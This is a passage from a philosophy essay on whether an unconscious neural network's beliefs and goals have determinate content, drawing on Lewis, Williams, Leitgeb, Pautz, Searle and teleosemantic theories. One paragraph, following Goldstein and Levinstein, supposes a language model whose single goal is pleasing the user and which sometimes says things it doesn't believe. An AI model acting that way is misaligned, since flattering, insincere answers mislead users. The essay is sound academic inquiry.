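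Schiffer objected that the word does not seem ambiguous in this way. He also thought that the reply gives up an attractive feature of supervaluation, the idea that vagueness lies in our descriptions and not in the world. In the later chapter, García-Carpintero answers that thoughts and descriptions are part of the world too, so a supporter of supervaluation should expect some things in the world to be vague. Supporters deny only that anything independent of minds and language is vague. As for the ambiguity, many philosophers since Gottlob Frege have held on other grounds that words can change their reference inside reports, and Schiffer's argument succeeds only if they are all wrong.

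McGee and Brian McLaughlin raised a related problem about counting. Mount Kilimanjaro has no exact edge, so billions of slightly different bodies of land are equally good candidates for being the mountain. If Al had a separate thought about each, every true thought he had about Kilimanjaro would come with billions of false ones. García-Carpintero replies that Al has one vague thought related to all of these bodies of land. The same reply helps with Lewis's more daring way of counting. If plant 7 is healthy and has red leaves, we can say that one internal state of the network is a single indeterminate belief with no definite truth value, rather than both a true belief and a false one.

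This reply is difficult to apply to an unconscious network, because García-Carpintero's later account of imprecise thoughts relies partly on experience. If someone holds their hands apart and says "The rod was this length", the thought is imprecise because the speaker's perceptual experience doesn't distinguish between nearly equal lengths. The version from 2000 is easier to adapt, since it represents a thought's imprecision by a set of things the thought might be about. We can give such a set for a network's state whether or not the network has experiences.

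### When our words are more definite than the network's states

Bob can report Al's statement accurately because Bob's "there" is vague in the same way as Al's. García-Carpintero compares his own answer to Schiffer with Rosanna Keefe's, which links the choices for the two words. Whichever precise region we choose for Al's "there", we must also choose for Bob's, so the report is true on every choice.

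But a reporter may use more precise words than the speaker did. Suppose Renata says "Harry is bald", and having fewer than 1,000 hairs is one admissible way of making "bald" precise. Someone reports her as saying that Harry has fewer than 1,000 hairs. On Keefe's view, this report is indeterminate, since it is correct on one way of making Renata's word precise and incorrect on others. On García-Carpintero's view, the report is also not true, and we can call it false if it implies that Renata expressed a precise thought.

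The claim that the greenhouse network wants healthy plants is a report of this kind, because our word "healthy" distinguishes between the candidates and the network's state does not. On Keefe's treatment the claim is indeterminate, as in the table of attributions above. If we read it as implying that the network's goal is definite, it is false. The claim that the network wants green leaves is then false for the same reason, and so is the claim that it wants one or the other. The "or" claim is true only if we read both halves in Keefe's way.

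Keefe's treatment, combined with the view that experience gives human thoughts their definite content, has the surprising result that the more definite our own words are, the harder it is to report an unconscious network's beliefs with them. None of these authors discusses the combination. Suppose that our word "rabbit" refers determinately to whole, lasting rabbits, while a state of the network is indeterminate between rabbits and rabbit stages. Then "The network believes that a rabbit is near" is not supertrue, because it is incorrect on the stage candidate, even though the two candidates are nearly equivalent. If our word were as indeterminate as the network's state, we could link the two choices, interpreting both as about rabbits or both as about rabbit stages, and the same report would be supertrue.

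We can often avoid the problem by reporting less. "The network has a belief that is true exactly when a rabbit is near" is supertrue even if our words are fully determinate, because the belief has the same truth conditions on both candidates. We could also invent a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever the network's state refers to. A report using that word would be supertrue but almost as uninformative as "'i' refers to i".

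The greenhouse network's candidates have different truth conditions, so we can't report a shared one. The most informative report we can give is to list the candidates and say that nothing determines which is right.

### An alternative that keeps ordinary truth

Hannes Leitgeb's *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* starts from the same admissible interpretations but keeps the ordinary notion of truth, on which an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is. Leitgeb adapts a method that Frank Ramsey devised for scientific theories. Ramsey replaced a theory's special term, such as "electron", with "there is something such that", and Leitgeb does the same to the phrase "the intended interpretation". Ordinary semantics assumes that a language has exactly one intended interpretation and defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Leitgeb assumes only that at least one admissible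 interpretation makes all and only the true sentences true.

We can compare this with supertruth and with subtruth, the looser standard on which truth on one admissible interpretation is enough. Let Adm be the set of admissible interpretations, F an interpretation and A a sentence.

- **Supertruth:** A is supertrue if and only if, for every F in Adm, A is true on F.
- **Subtruth:** A is subtrue if and only if, for some F in Adm, A is true on F.
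- **Leitgeb's truth:** for some F in Adm, every sentence A is true if and only if A is true on F.

A sentence and its denial can both be subtrue, because each can be true on a different interpretation. Leitgeb's definition requires a single interpretation for all sentences, so exactly one of a sentence and its denial is true.

Leitgeb illustrates this with a definition of square roots that covers only zero and the positive numbers. Under this definition, "2 is the square root of 4" is true and "2 is the square root of 9" is false. The definition does not cover "2 is the square root of −4", so on supervaluation this sentence has no truth value. On Leitgeb's account it is either true or false, but neither the definition nor any mathematical fact determines which. He accepts that a sentence can be true without any fact making it true. On his account, a sentence is determinately true only if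 it is true on every admissible interpretation.

If we apply Leitgeb's account to the greenhouse network, "It wants healthy plants or it wants green leaves" is still true, but now one half of it is true and the other is false. We could not find out which half is true by inspecting the network's weights. The facts about the network are the same as before, so this does not reveal a hidden goal. The attributions that are determinately true on this account are exactly those that are supertrue.

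The main difference is in which inferences we may make. If truth is supertruth, "It wants healthy plants" can't be true unless "It determinately wants healthy plants" is also true, so we may infer the second from the first. Ordinary logic would then let us conclude, "If it wants healthy plants, it determinately wants healthy plants." But this conclusion is not supertrue. On the health candidate, its first half is true, but its second half is false because the leaf candidate is also admissible. On Leitgeb's account, the network could want healthy plants without determinately doing so, so the first inference fails and the problem doesn't arise. Williams, by contrast, argues that supervaluation does not require us to revise classical logic.

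Leitgeb's account may be simpler to use for an interpreter who often reasons from suppositions about a network's goals. But it could also mislead, because someone told that exactly one of the two goal attributions is true is likely to look for the true one, although nothing could settle which it is. The account also fits awkwardly with Field's proposal about confidence. If exactly one attribution is true, it is natural to divide our confidence between them so that it adds up to 1, but Field recommends having no confidence in either.

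Both accounts require the network to have at least one candidate. If its admissible set were empty, every attribution would be supertrue, since no candidate would make it false. "It wants healthy plants" and "It does not want healthy plants" would both be supertrue, which is absurd. Leitgeb's account would fail differently, because its claim that an admissible interpretation exists would be false. He suggests that we could then use a wider set of interpretations that are approximately admissible. For a network, these would be assignments of content that fit most, but not all, of the facts that bear on content.

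## The view that the candidates are few or nearly equivalent

A candidate interpretation of a network must fit a great many physical facts, such as the network's weights, its training, what its cameras have recorded and what it would do in situations that never arise. Some philosophers think that facts like these settle what a system believes and wants, or leave open only differences that hardly matter. If they are right, a network could have a nearly definite goal without any conscious experience to supply it.

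### Lewis's constraints on belief and desire

Lewis introduced Karl, the man whose attitudes he counted in two ways, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He presupposes there that two Karls with the same physical make-up and history could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. If the physical facts leave open what Karl believes, wants or means, the question has no answer.

Someone can accept this presupposition and still hold that content depends on experience, if the physical facts also settle what a person experiences. The case against needing experience therefore rests on Lewis's constraints on which interpretations of a physical system are acceptable. Of the six he lists, four concern language and two apply directly to beliefs and desires.

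The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hopes to state this in terms of expected utility, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding the products. Whatever Karl does should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done.

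The principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life to a cruder one that would give him our own beliefs. In Lewis's version, some shared way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence and roughly to Karl's from his, including his understandable mistakes. Similarly, some shared set of basic values should yield our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's given his. The match is only approximate, because training can change how people generalise and what they like.

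The chess program's winning and losing interpretations satisfy the rationalization principle equally well, because swapping winning and losing in both the beliefs and the values leaves every expected utility the same. The principle of charity favours the winning interpretation. In training, moves like the program's queen move led to wins much more often than to losses, and none of us would think it reasonable for a learner to conclude from this record that they lead to losses. Once we accept that the program believes the move will win, it follows from the rationalization principle that the program wants to win.

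A critic could object that the program never observed those results and that they only adjusted its weights. Lewis counts Karl's training as well as his evidence, but he has in mind a person who sees and remembers. The part of charity that concerns desires is even harder to apply, because a chess program has not had a life that would give it anything like human values. The argument for a definite goal therefore depends on fixing the program's beliefs first.

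### Three sorts of indeterminacy

Lewis leaves open whether his constraints allow one solution or many, and distinguishes three ways in which there could be more than one.

- **In the parts of sentences:** The truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the words in them mean.
- **From compromise:** No interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly, and there are several equally good ways of balancing them. Lewis suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example.
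- **From two perfect solutions:** Two interpretations fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences.

Lewis accepts the first two but rejects the third, saying that nobody has given a convincing example of it. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

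Lewis calls this a "Credo", and it is more a commitment than an argument. No proof could count against it, since he would treat any such proof as evidence of a missing constraint. This attitude can still be reasonable, because we are surer that people have fairly definite beliefs than that a list of six principles is complete, and Lewis admits that he may have overlooked important ones.

But that confidence comes from our acquaintance with people. Lewis draws his constraints from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons, whose factual claim is that nearly every human being has a system of beliefs and desires that fits the theory. We have no similar certainty about an unconscious network. Someone who holds that experience fixes content can accept Lewis's credo and say that experience is the missing constraint. On that view, Karl's beliefs would be definite but the network's would not.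 Lewis would insist that any further constraint be a platitude of common sense, and it is debatable whether this one is.

The indeterminacy that Lewis accepts may matter more for networks than the kind he rejects. The greenhouse network that waters its red-leaved plants only on some days has indeterminacy from compromise, because neither of its candidate goals fits everything it does. Lewis sets no limit on how much the compromises can differ. The thief might want the goods, or the thrill, or to be caught. An erratically trained network could have candidates that differ just as much, even if there can never be two perfect solutions.

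### Twenty-four ways to reassign four objects

The first sort of indeterminacy can produce very large admissible sets. Suppose a network monitors a field containing a rabbit, a fox, a stone and a tree. It has an internal symbol for each (R, F, S and T) and a symbol MOVES. On the ordinary interpretation, MOVES applies to the rabbit and the fox.

We can now replace the rabbit with the fox, the fox with the stone, the stone with the tree, and the tree with the rabbit. R then refers to the fox, F to the stone, S to the tree, and T to the rabbit. Under the same replacements, MOVES applies to the fox and the stone.

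| Internal sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation | Value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R MOVES | the rabbit is one of {rabbit, fox} | the fox is one of {fox, stone} | true |
| F MOVES | the fox is one of {rabbit, fox} | the stone is one of {fox, stone} | true |
| S MOVES | the stone is one of {rabbit, fox} | the tree is one of {fox, stone} | false |
| T MOVES | the tree is one of {rabbit, fox} | the rabbit is one of {fox, stone} | false |

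*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) gives a short proof that this always works. Call the reassignment φ. A name that used to refer to an object a now refers to φ(a). Let each predicate now apply to an object x exactly when it used to apply to φ⁻¹(x), the object that x replaced. The predicate then applies to φ(a) exactly when it used to apply to φ⁻¹(φ(a)), which is a. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so do the longer sentences built from them. For instance, "Exactly two things move" stays true because the reassignment never gives two objects the same replacement.

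We can replace the rabbit with any of the four objects, the fox with any of the remaining three, and the stone with either of the last two. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 reassignments, including the one that leaves everything where it was. With ten objects there would be 3,628,800.

The shifted interpretation can also keep each sentence's truth conditions. We read MOVES as "replaces something that moves". If the rabbit stops, the fox no longer replaces a moving thing, so R MOVES becomes false on both the shifted and the ordinary interpretation. On all 24 candidates, R MOVES is true exactly when the rabbit moves. What R refers to varies between candidates, but the truth conditions of every whole thought stay the same. If one of the network's goals is that the rabbit should move, the same circumstances would satisfy it on every candidate.

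Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this extreme way. *Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) explains why this seemed harmless to him. For Davidson, reference is only a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences. Ten names and ten predicates make a hundred simple sentences. Someone could learn the truth conditions of each sentence separately, but it is easier to learn twenty facts about the words and derive the truth conditions from them. On this view, a different set of twenty facts that yields the same hundred results is equally correct.

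Davidson also doubted that anyone could define reference through causal relations between words and things. Those who think this can be done will reject the 23 unusual candidates, because the rabbit activates R and the fox does not. The candidates also require the network's thoughts to have parts that work like words. Lewis regarded it as an open empirical question whether our own thoughts have such parts, as Schwarz notes in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*. If a network's belief that the rabbit is moving has no separate parts for the rabbit and for moving, it has no parts whose reference the candidates could reassign.

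### What extreme indeterminacy does to reasoning

Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, argues that Davidson's position has more serious drawbacks than it seems to. The argument concerns this extreme indeterminacy and does not generally apply to moderate kinds, such as whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit stages.

Many people would reject the extreme kind of indeterminacy simply because they cannot believe it. Williams thinks this is a weak objection to a view that a serious philosopher held. Vann McGee objects that the rabbit could exist in circumstances where the fox does not, and that R, on our shifted interpretation, would then refer to something that does not exist. Williams replies that we already refer to Beethoven, who no longer exists, and that it is unclear why referring to things that don't exist in some possible circumstance should be any worse.

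His own objection starts from an inference: "Annie is female. Jen is female. So Annie and Jen are female." We think this is good reasoning because of its form, but form guarantees a true conclusion only if the words keep their reference from one sentence to the next. "It is now five o'clock, so it is now five o'clock" has a valid form, but if we pause for an hour in the middle, the premise can be true and the conclusion false.

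We can join two of Davidson's unusual interpretations, using the first until a certain moment and the second from then on. Each assigns the right truth conditions to every whole sentence, so the joined interpretation does too. If only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter, the joined interpretation is also a candidate. "Annie" might then refer to the Taj Mahal in an argument's premise and to the Great Wall of China in its conclusion. No fact settles whether it does, so no inference we make is determinately good because of its form.

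The joined interpretation would not mislead us about Annie and Jen, because every sentence still has its ordinary truth conditions. But we would lose the usual explanation of why deduction is so reliable. Davidson could look for another explanation that refers only to whole sentences. Williams thinks the loss is too great, since deduction is one of the main ways we extend our knowledge.

The 24 candidates look less harmless when a network solves problems in several steps. They all assign the network the same beliefs at each step, but if we may use different candidates at different steps, there is no fact about whether R stands for the same thing at the first step and the fifth. We could require a candidate to keep the same referents over time. But then we admit that facts other than the truth conditions of whole thoughts bear on content, and more such facts may exclude most of the 24. Williams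 makes a similar point about moderate indeterminacy. Whatever prevents "rabbit" from referring to distant stars may also prevent it from switching between rabbits and rabbit stages in the middle of an argument.

### Preferring natural contents

In later papers, Lewis proposed a constraint that would exclude the unusual interpretations. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Green is fairly natural, while "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it, is not. Under his constraint, the correct interpretation assigns the more natural contents, other things being equal.

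Williams shows that this follows from Lewis's general view that a good theory fits the data and is simple. To compare two theories for simplicity, we write both out in the vocabulary of fundamental physics and see which is shorter. The unusual interpretation of MOVES as "replaces something that moves" adds to the ordinary definition. If the ordinary definition has n symbols, the only definition we know how to give for the unusual interpretation has at least n + 1. There are exceptions where the world or the subject is symmetrical, as with the two square roots of −1, but these cause little trouble.

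Naturalness would considerably narrow the candidates for a network's goals. The greenhouse network's behaviour so far fits the goal of healthy plants, but it fits equally well the goal of healthy plants until the end of 2040 and dead plants after that. We can reject the second goal without waiting until 2041 because it is less natural. Naturalness is less helpful in choosing between healthy plants and green leaves. It might even favour green leaves, whatever the growers had in mind, because "green" probably has a shorter physical definition than "healthy".

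Williams argues that the constraint could also select an entirely wrong interpretation. For example, a theory might consist of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We can make both true by interpreting them as being about the numbers 0 and 1 and letting "dog" apply only to 0. The same method works for any consistent theory that does not require infinitely many things. We use as many numbers as we need and list the ones to which each predicate applies. If we did this for everything people find too obvious to question, the list would be enormous, but its length would not depend on what dogs are made of.

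The length of a physical definition of "dog" depends on how many layers of smaller particles lie beneath quarks. We can imagine a series of worlds that are like ours down to the level of quarks. In the first, quarks consist of smaller particles. In the second, those particles consist of smaller ones still, and so on. Each new layer makes the definition longer, until it is longer than the list of numbers and the interpretation that uses numbers becomes the simpler one. The people in that world behave exactly as we do, yet their word "dog" refers to numbers. We have no good reason to think that our own world has too few layers for this to happen, and if it has enough, naturalness would give our words definite but absurd referents.

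This argument assumes that only the most fundamental physical properties are perfectly natural, and that an interpretation needs only to make our commonplace beliefs true and to be as simple as possible. Schwarz denies that Lewis held the second assumption. On Schwarz's reading, Lewis used naturalness mainly to fix the contents of beliefs and desires, and combined it with causal constraints. For example, a state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for a visual experience of something round. We can adapt this to a network by leaving out the word "experience". Numbers do not reflect light into a camera, so an interpretation on which the network's visual states represent numbers would fit the causal constraints very badly.

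Schwarz also doubts that much indeterminacy about belief and desire would remain. Lewis's argument that behaviour and evidence leave content open uses a simplified model, in which the rival interpretations differ only over fairly remote possibilities. Lewis's full theory takes into account other actual and possible individuals in the same state, some of whom would encounter situations where the rivals differ. Any remaining indeterminacy might be like that between adding and "quadding", which gives different results from addition only for very large numbers. We could apply this suggestion to a network by setting a copy's clock to 2041 and seeing whether it starts killing plants. However, Schwarz does not prove that the other individuals would always settle which interpretation is correct.

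### The frog's fly detector

Another group of theories, called teleosemantic, holds that a state represents what it has the biological function of representing, and that this function depends on why natural selection favoured the state. The standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. A state in its visual system occurs whenever something small and dark moves across its view. This state might represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food.

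| What passes the frog | "There is a fly" | "There is a small dark moving thing" | "There is food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary fly | true | true | true |
| an edible beetle | false | true | true |
| a poisonous fly | true | true | false |
| a lead pellet on a thread | false | true | false |

The frog snaps at all four, so its behaviour does not show which content is right, and its evolutionary history does not obviously do so either. Its ancestors did well because they caught flies, because they caught small dark moving things, and because they caught food. In the ponds where they evolved, these were nearly always the same events.

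*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes Karen Neander's answer for the case of toads. On her account, a perceptual state represents the features that it has the function of responding to. Toads with states that responded to small, dark, moving objects were better at hunting flies, so the states represent small, dark, moving objects. A toad that snaps at a pellet is therefore not mistaken about it, although snapping at it does the toad no good. If we ask instead which benefit explains why the state survived, "food" looks like the best answer, because no toad ever gained anything by swallowing a pellet. Ruth Millikan's theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, ties a state's content to the function of the system that produces it. We would still have to decide whether that function is to detect certain features or to get the animal fed.

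To assign a single content, a theory of this kind therefore needs a rule about which part of the selection history counts. If no fact favours one rule over another, the frog's state is indeterminate between the three contents. This admissible set is much smaller than Davidson would allow, and every member concerns something in front of the frog. But unlike the 24 reassignments, the three contents have different truth conditions. They are nearly equivalent in an ordinary pond, but they differ in truth value when someone dangles a pellet.

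Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the part of natural selection for a language model. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps the traits that help an animal survive. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a definite direction, since both processes give us a standard for when a system is working normally.

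Training might even leave less open than evolution does, because someone has to write down a scoring rule. Suppose the greenhouse network was scored by the number of green pixels in a photograph. That is a reason to say its function is to produce green leaves, even if every healthy plant in its training was green. But the growers chose that rule because they wanted healthy plants, and they would have discarded a network that failed to grow them. That is a reason to say its function is to keep plants healthy, so we again have to decide which part of the history counts.

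### Applying these theories to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of several theories of representation at once. Together, the theories require that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein cite, for example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello whose internal states track the position on the board.

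Combining several conditions is a promising way to narrow down content. Goldstein and Levinstein note that structure alone is not enough, because different sets of physical properties can have the same structure. If we also require that a state carry information about one of these sets, we can exclude the others. Goldstein and Levinstein do not argue that the five conditions together leave only one content for each state. They also set aside theories that base representation on experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have experiences.

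Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about goals. Language models can behave very differently after small changes in the prompt, so it is hard to see them as pursuing anything consistently. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to beat the user at chess and another wants to write a good poem. The other is that the model has a single stable goal across all conversations, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

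These two interpretations fit much of the same behaviour, but they differ in ordinary cases. If the user would be happier winning, the first agent still wants to win the chess game, while the second would prefer to lose. We might be able to decide between them by watching the model play someone who hates losing. If so, the choice is underdetermined only by the evidence we have so far. But we can't assume that a network has definite goals just because it has definite representations of a game board.

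In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider interpretationism, a theory that requires less of a system's internal states. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Consciousness is not required. For example, if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle predict this from the model's weights, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes what we told it. Attributing beliefs is useful even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office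 in Cambridge.

The third requirement could exclude the 24 reassignments. Anyone who used a shifted interpretation to predict a network's behaviour would first have to work out which object had replaced which. But what is easy to derive may depend on who derives it. Williams warns against a similar move in Lewis's theory. If we use people's judgements of simplicity to explain what fixes the content of all thoughts, we assume that those judgements already have content. The problem is less serious if we only want to interpret a network and take the content of human thoughts for granted.

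Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case in which a model seems to refer to someone by a name it has just invented. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. The name can't get its reference from the training data, in the way a photocopy's words get theirs from the original text, because nobody there uses it for Robespierre. A simple explanation is that the model intended to refer to him.

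Even if the model did have an intention, its content may not be fully definite. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. For an interpretationist, which man the model means depends on which hypothesis better explains what the model does and would do. If we asked where Marion Starlight was born and the model consistently answered "Arras", Robespierre's birthplace, that would favour Robespierre. If it answered "Arras" half the time and "Decize", Saint-Just's birthplace, the other half, both men would remain candidates.

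## The view that without consciousness content is wildly open

A language model's output about where Marion Starlight was born is one more physical fact about the model. Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that such facts never determine a single correct answer about content, perhaps not even when they include the links between a system's states and its surroundings.

### The argument from determinacy

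Pautz reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. Physical facts cannot fix them.
3. If physical facts cannot, only cognitive experience can. This is experience that belongs to thinking itself, over and above sights, sounds, mental images, bodily feelings and emotions.
4. So cognitive experience fixes what we believe and mean.

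The evidence for cognitive experience comes from introspection. For example, thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that more than the words in our heads differs, since many conscious thoughts come without words. While discussing philosophy in a workshop, we may reach for a tool and think, wordlessly, that it is in a certain cabinet. The words can also stay the same while the thought changes. "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether we take it to mean that relatives who visit us can be boring or that going to see them can be.

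If physical facts cannot fix content, an unconscious network has more than one candidate content, but the candidates might still be nearly equivalent. In the rabbit example they are close, because a network that chases rabbits off a lawn also chases undetached rabbit parts off it. Williams found that the part interpretation gives odd results in fairly ordinary sentences, so if the network uses language, the part candidate might not be admissible.

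Horgan and Tienson also ask us to imagine a creature whose lifetime of experience exactly matches our own, although it may be a brain in a vat. If we both seem to see a crooked picture, each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of whoever is having it. They conclude that experience alone can determine content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that this would show only that experience is enough for content, not that content requires experience. A zombie, a physical copy of a person without any experience, could still have the same contents as that person. The case that an unconscious network's content is wildly open therefore has to rest on the claim that physical facts cannot fix content.

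### Wanting water and wanting H2O

Searle argued for a related conclusion in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). We always think of a thing under some aspect. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, but anything they do to get water is also a way to get H2O, so their behaviour fits either desire. Searle held that facts about neurons don't determine the aspect either. They can be evidence for it, but they are not what having it consists in. He concluded that an unconscious state has a definite aspect only because it could become conscious.

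No state of an unconscious network could become conscious, so on Searle's argument nothing settles whether our greenhouse network represents water as water or as H2O. Searle drew the stronger conclusion that such states have no content of their own at all. But if we conclude only that the content is indeterminate, the two candidates are close. Most philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H2O, in which case a belief about water is true in exactly the same circumstances as the matching belief about H2O. We could tell the candidates apart only by asking under which aspect the network represents water, for example whether it takes the stuff in its pipes to contain hydrogen. A critic of Searle could add that the network's organisation sometimes settles this, since a state that plays no part in any inference about hydrogen is a poor candidate for representing water as H2O.

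Experience may not be enough to settle such questions either. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) imagines Lewis's Karl as an early human without language. When Karl is thirsty, there may be no fact about whether he wants the substance with water's underlying nature or anything that looks and tastes like water. Pautz suggests that this became definite only when Karl's community had a word for the substance.

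### Sums too large to compute

Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition, which he drew from Wittgenstein, has the same form as Quine's puzzle about rabbits. Let "quus" stand for a function that matches addition for all numbers small enough for us to compute with but gives 5 for any larger ones. Anyone who says that 68 plus 57 is 125 could equally well mean that 68 quus 57 is 125. There are infinitely many functions like this, each differing from addition at a different point beyond our reach. As Pautz explains, our dispositions are finite. We have none that involve numerals too long for us to use, so our dispositions cannot fit addition any better than they fit its rivals.

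A network that totals invoices has the same limitation. If its plus sign means quus, every total it ever produces is still correct, and it is still trying to find out what the customer owes. Pautz gives a similar example with "friend*", a word that applies to the same people as "friend" except in very remote possibilities. There could be infinitely many of these rival interpretations, and they could still be nearly equivalent.

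Alternative functions would matter more if they differed from addition within the system's ordinary range. A simple eight-bit adding circuit starts again from zero after 255, so it gives 44 for 200 plus 100. This answer is wrong if the circuit represents ordinary addition, but right if it represents addition that wraps around after 255. The circuit's dispositions cover such cases and favour the wrap-around function, while its designer may have intended ordinary addition. How open the content is therefore depends on whether the designer's intention counts.

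### Pautz's objections

Pautz agrees that consciousness is the source of determinate content but rejects Graham, Horgan and Tienson's argument for it. He points out that physicalists have many replies to Quine and Kripke. Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute these one by one nor give a general reason why all of them must fail. An older alternative, associated with Franz Brentano, holds that aboutness is a basic feature of the mind that we can't explain in other terms. Someone who accepts this view can hold that our thoughts are determinate without believing in cognitive experience.

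We could also deny that our thoughts are generally determinate. Perhaps perceptual beliefs have definite contents while beliefs about electrons do not. Horgan and Graham answer that determinacy is just obvious. Pautz asks us to imagine people who share our bodies, words and sensory experiences but lack cognitive experience. They would also say that their thoughts are obviously determinate, and on Horgan and Graham's view they would be wrong. So introspection can't be a reliable guide here.

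Pautz mainly objects that the argument ignores sensory experience. Suppose a hunter called Elmer sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal, imagines eating it and says "There's a rabbit." If cognitive experience fixes content, we could in principle swap Elmer's experience of thinking about rabbits with the experience of thinking about undetached rabbit parts, without changing anything else. Elmer would then be thinking about a rabbit part while looking at the whole rabbit and insisting that he meant the whole rabbit. Pautz finds this absurd. A defender could reply that such a swap is impossible because cognitive experience is necessarily connected with what we see, say and do. But Pautz thinks the defender would then have to explain these connections.

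### Why evidence matters

Pautz keeps Lewis's method of finding the best interpretation but adds sensory experience to the facts that an interpretation has to fit. Suppose Karl reaches for a round object. We could explain the movement by saying that he wants a round thing and believes one is in front of him, or that he wants a saucer of mud and believes one is in front of him. Lewis's principle of charity excludes the mud interpretation, because someone who seems to see a round thing has reason to believe that there is one, and a basic desire for mud would be unreasonable. But charity can exclude it only if something determines what Karl's evidence is. According to Pautz, Karl's sensory experience determines this, and the content of that experience does not depend on any interpretation.

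Pautz argues that a zombie has no evidence because it has no experience. Without evidence, charity gives no reason to prefer any other interpretation to the one about mud. If zombies have beliefs at all, there is "massive indeterminacy" about their contents. Pautz reaches the same conclusion about Robot Karl, a machine that works like Karl but is aware of nothing. The robot has many equally good interpretations, which differ about what it perceives, believes and wants. If Pautz is right, an unconscious network's admissible set is wildly open, because it includes interpretations as different as wanting a round thing and wanting a saucer of mud.

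Pautz supports this view by imagining an ideal reasoner who knows every physical fact about a zombie but is told of no experiences. He argues that the reasoner could not work out any definite beliefs or desires, and he counts this as some evidence that the zombie has none. Physicalists can answer that the zombie's beliefs are definite even though nobody could deduce them from the physical facts, just as nobody could have deduced that water is H2O from the meanings of the words. Pautz replies that physicalists would still need at least a sketch of how physical facts determine one content, and that attempts to provide one have a poor record.

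The disagreement depends largely on what counts as evidence. When a round object is in front of a network's camera, the network registers a round shape. If this is the kind of evidence charity requires, we can rule out the mud for the network as we did for Karl. Lewis's causal constraints on visual states would support this. Pautz objects that what we experience depends on processing inside the brain, not on causal links with the world. This objection doesn't apply to an unconscious network, because its camera states only need to carry information, not be experiences. But Pautz also doubts that causal links can determine which of several things a state is about, and this doubt applies to camera states too.

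### Black on the outside, red on the inside

Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, imagines a planet on which every surface is black, grey or white. Each object has a smaller, coloured object hidden inside it, with red ones inside black objects and green ones inside white objects. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so that changing either one changes the other. Mary looks at a black rock with a red rock inside it. Her visual system responds equally to both colours, since the red inside causes the black outside, which affects her eyes.

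A physicalist who thinks that perceiving a colour consists in some causal relation to it has to say which colour Mary perceives. She is bound to have one relation only to the black, which Pautz calls tracking-17, and a very similar one only to the red, which he calls tracking-18. The second might differ only by one extra causal step. The physicalist could say that perceiving is tracking-17, so that Mary sees black. But the two relations are almost the same, while being aware of a colour is hugely different from not being aware of it. The physicalist could say instead that there is no fact about which colour she sees. Pautz thinks this makes no sense, because what an experience is like can't be so radically indeterminate. He concludes that awareness of a colour is a further relation that we cannot reduce to any kind of tracking.

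If we replace Mary with an unconscious network, we can accept that one of its states is indeterminate between the black outside and the red inside, because there is nothing it is like to be the network. This applies Pautz's example to a new case, although it fits what he says about Robot Karl. The candidate contents differ more obviously than those in the earlier examples. If the network collects such rocks, it wants things with black surfaces on one candidate and things with red insides on the other.

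On that planet, however, both goals lead the network to the same rocks, much as both of the coin-sorting network's goals led it to the same coins. The difference between the goals would matter if we brought the network to Earth and it picked up a lump of coal, which is black all the way through.

The planet example is artificial, but the problem behind it is common. Several causal steps lie between a leaf and the greenhouse network's decisions, including the light the leaf reflects and the pixels in the camera's image. On one candidate, the network wants green leaves, and on another it wants green pixels. Holding a green card in front of the lens would satisfy the second goal, so if the network could do this and consistently didn't, we would have a reason to reject the pixel candidate. We can't always run such a test, but where we can, the set of candidates is less open than the number of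 causal steps suggests.

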